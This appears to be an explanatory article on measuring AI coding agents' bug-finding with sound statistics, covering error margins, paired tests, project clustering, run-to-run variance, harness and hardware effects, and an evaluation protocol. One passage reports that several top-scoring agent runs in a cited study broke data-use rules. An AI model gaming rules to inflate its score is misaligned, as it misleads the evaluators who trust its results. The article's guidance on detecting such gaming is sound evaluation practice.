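In an invented comparison, models A and B search the same code, which contains 105 known bugs. A finds 58 (55%) and B finds 50 (48%).

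### How precise is 55%?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger collection. A's score is then an estimate of the share it would find of all such bugs. If the bugs are independent, so that A's success on one doesn't help to predict its success on another, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

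Here p is the share of bugs found and n is the total number of bugs. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% margin because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. For A, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 105), or about 9.5 points. Its true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 65%, a range that includes B's score. Halving the margin would take four times as many bugs.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this kind of formula usually gives margins that are far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It works well enough for A, but it is unreliable for scores near 0% and 100%. If a model finds none of the 105 bugs, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a model that finds 2% of such bugs on average would have a 12% chance of finding none.

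### Comparing bug by bug

Because both models searched for the same bugs, an evaluator can compare their results on each one.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 40 | 18 |
| A missed it | 10 | 37 |

The models had the same result on 77 bugs, which favours neither. That leaves 28 bugs that only one model found. If the models were equally good, each of those 28 would be like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the chance that 28 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 10, in either direction. This two-sided p-value is about 0.185. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, so A's lead is unproven. A split of 20 to 8 would have given 0.036.

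The lead in the comparison is 7.6 points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 9.8 points. If the models had searched for different sets of 105 bugs, the margin would have been 13.5 points, because one set could have been easier than the other.

Although A's lead is unproven, A could be anywhere from 2 points worse than B to 17 points better. If the two cost the same, A is still the better choice, but the team has little reason to pay much more for it.

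Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of d, the number of independent bugs must be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

The variance v measures how much the difference between the models varies from bug to bug. Here v is about 0.26 and d is 0.076, so the team would need about 350 bugs.

Public leaderboards often can't separate the top models either. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each resolved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all resolved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164.

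### Bugs from the same project

Suppose the 105 bugs come from five projects, with 21 in each. A model may do well throughout one project because it knows the language or the subject, and badly throughout another. Results for bugs in the same project are then correlated, so the 105 bugs provide less information than 105 independent ones would.

The within-project correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if results within a project are no more alike than results from different projects, and 1 if a model always finds either all of a project's bugs or none. With m bugs in each project, the loss of information is:

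design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3. The 105 bugs then carry as much information as 35 independent ones, and the margin of error on A's score grows by a factor of √3, to about 16 points. The margin of error on A's lead over B would also grow if the lead varied a lot between projects, but not if it was similar in each.

| Projects | Bugs in each | Total bugs | Worth in independent bugs | Margin on a score of 55% |
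|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 105 | 35 | 16 points |
| 5 | 42 | 210 | 41 | 15 points |
| 10 | 21 | 210 | 70 | 12 points |
| 21 | 5 | 105 | 75 | 11 points |

Doubling the number of bugs in each project hardly helps, but spreading the original 105 over 21 projects helps a lot. Even an unlimited number of bugs from five projects would give only as much information as 50 independent bugs. Adding projects therefore usually helps more than adding bugs to each one, although each new project takes time to set up.

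The 16-point margin is also inexact, because five projects are too few to measure well how much projects differ. A common correction replaces 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the margin to about 23 points. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that margins for grouped data can still be badly wrong in small samples.

Measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found a median within-repository correlation of 0.034. On a mathematics test made of many variants of the same questions, one model's results had a correlation of 0.74. Success at finding bugs may depend more on the project than success at repairing reported bugs does. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in SWE-sweep, for instance, varied greatly from project to project.

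Qiu also found that drawing 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as drawing 26 at random from the whole benchmark. The usual correction, resampling whole repositories from the results, failed when there were too few repositories. Its nominal 95% ranges contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one. Estimating the correlation from earlier submissions worked much better, and three submissions were nearly as useful as ten.

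If a team cares only about how the models do on its own five projects, and has tested the models on all five, the choice of projects adds no uncertainty.

The margin is 1.96 times the standard error, and ignoring groups of related questions can make the standard error much too small. Miller found a reading test on which the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small.

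### Running the same model again

The same model can get different results on the same bugs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses, at two settings each, ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With the same model, harness and setting, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

In one case, two runs of a model used a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

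For a typical amount of variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 36. Those runs would show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not whether it is also better on other tasks. In one of Miller's examples, running every question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so after a few runs an evaluator gains more from adding bugs than from repeating runs.

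How to combine the runs also depends on what the team wants to know. In Huryn's three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed an average of 51.3 planted bugs per run, and the union, which counts every bug fixed in at least one run, was 64. The average estimates how many bugs a team would get fixed from a single run, while the union is how many it would get fixed if it paid for all three and checked all the results.

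In Paina and colleagues' benchmark, Muse Spark 1.3 had an average recall of 15.9%, but five runs together found 26.7% of the reference bugs. Each additional run adds less. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), where agents look for planted defects by operating a program's graphical interface, a second run of GLM-5.3-Flash added 10.2 points to recall and a fourth added only 4.5.

Combining findings from several runs also accumulates false alarms, which often differ between runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five Claude configurations scan ten small web applications five times each. Of the distinct findings, 85% of those that matched the reference list appeared in all five runs, while half of those that didn't match appeared in only one. The list came from a scanner made by the researchers' own company, so some unmatched findings were probably real. A finding can also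 be wrong even when every run repeats it. All 25 scans of one application reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the function only printed the query and never ran it.

The best run is harder to interpret. Its score rises with the number of attempts, so comparing A's best of ten with B's best of three would be unfair. A team also can't benefit from the best run unless it can identify it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a task where this was possible. Agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights. The researchers chose among attempts by their scores on one set of flights, then measured the chosen program on another.

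Keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program. But when two combinations of agent and model were compared using three runs, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules about using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so an evaluator who reports the best run has to check it for gaming first.

### Effort, budget and harness

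Most developers let users choose how much a model reasons, and in a bug hunt this setting can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 0.5% of the bugs in Lieret and colleagues' benchmark at its default setting, for $0.04 per repository. It fixed 1.4% at high effort for $0.28, and 2.5% at extra high effort for $2.24. But on the much smaller applications that Tal and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same at medium and high effort, though high effort cost twice as much.

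Settings with the same name at different companies don't involve the same amount of work. Running each model at several settings and comparing what they achieve for the same money is fairer. Limits on spending or time can also make results understate what a model can do, as the cost limit in CyberGym-E2E did for Claude Opus 4.6.

The effect of the harness is harder to predict. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified tasks, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they reran the same one. Without the repeats, they could have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of the harness.

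Some combinations of model and harness did make a real difference. On 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the harness OpenCode than in the other two. OpenCode didn't continue responses that had reached a length limit, which probably explains much of the gap. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in another harness. One model also cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

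Those tasks came with a description of the bug. When an agent has to find bugs itself, the harness may matter more, because it can determine how much of the code the agent examines. Claude Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the defects in *GUITAR-Bench* when it ran in Claude Code and 42.1% in a simple harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse in Claude Code than in the simple harness, so a comparison using only the simple harness would have shown a much smaller gap between the two models.

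A low score may therefore reflect a weak prompt or harness instead of a weak model. In PROBE, an evaluator who had tried only one plain prompt per repository, without splitting up the work, might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Luna could hardly find bugs. Evaluators can reduce this risk by putting the same effort into improving each model's prompt, using practice bugs that don't count towards the score, but a low score is still only a lower limit on what the model could do.

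### The computer running the test

Memory and processing power can also affect scores. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of resource limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Under the strictest limits, the system stopped any attempt that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly.

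Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts under the strict limit, 2.1% when agents could use three times the recommended amount, and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended amount, the success rate didn't clearly change, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose faster than the error rate fell. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strict limit, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

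A memory limit can change which model scores best, because some approaches are possible only with extra memory. In one task, some models started by installing a large collection of data-science software and, under a tight limit, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others programmed the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but didn't measure this variation.

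Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from a test. Epoch AI says that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 tasks make up 4.6% of the benchmark, which is larger than many of the gaps between models on its leaderboard.

### A protocol for a team's own code

A team choosing a model for its own code could proceed as follows:

1. **Write the plan first.** Decide how large a lead would change the choice of model, how many runs each model gets, and whether the average or the union will count.
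2. **Choose the bugs.** Take real bugs that developers fixed after the models' training data ends, and confirm each with a test that fails on the old code. Prefer a few bugs from each of many projects to many bugs from a few. Set some aside for improving the prompts.
3. **Add clean controls.** Plant some extra bugs, and include copies of the same code without them to measure false alarms.
4. **Seal the environment.** Remove later commits and block the internet, as Cursor did, so that agents can't look up the fixes.
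5. **Match the conditions.** Give every model the same computer, time limit and budget, and alternate between models so that a slow afternoon doesn't affect only one of them. Decide beforehand how to count crashes.
6. **Grade blind.** Remove the models' names and mix their reports together before anyone judges them. Have two people grade some of the same reports separately, to see how often they disagree.
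7. **Get a human baseline.** Ask engineers who don't know the answers to search the same code for a fixed number of hours. Without this, nobody can say whether 55% is a good score. Record how well each engineer already knew the project.
8. **Report the costs and the uncertainty.** Publish the results of every run and project, with margins for the differences between models. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the paired and grouped calculations. Include the time people spend reading reports. If A submits 400 reports and B submits 150, and each takes ten minutes to check, A's eight extra bugs cost the team about 42 more hours.
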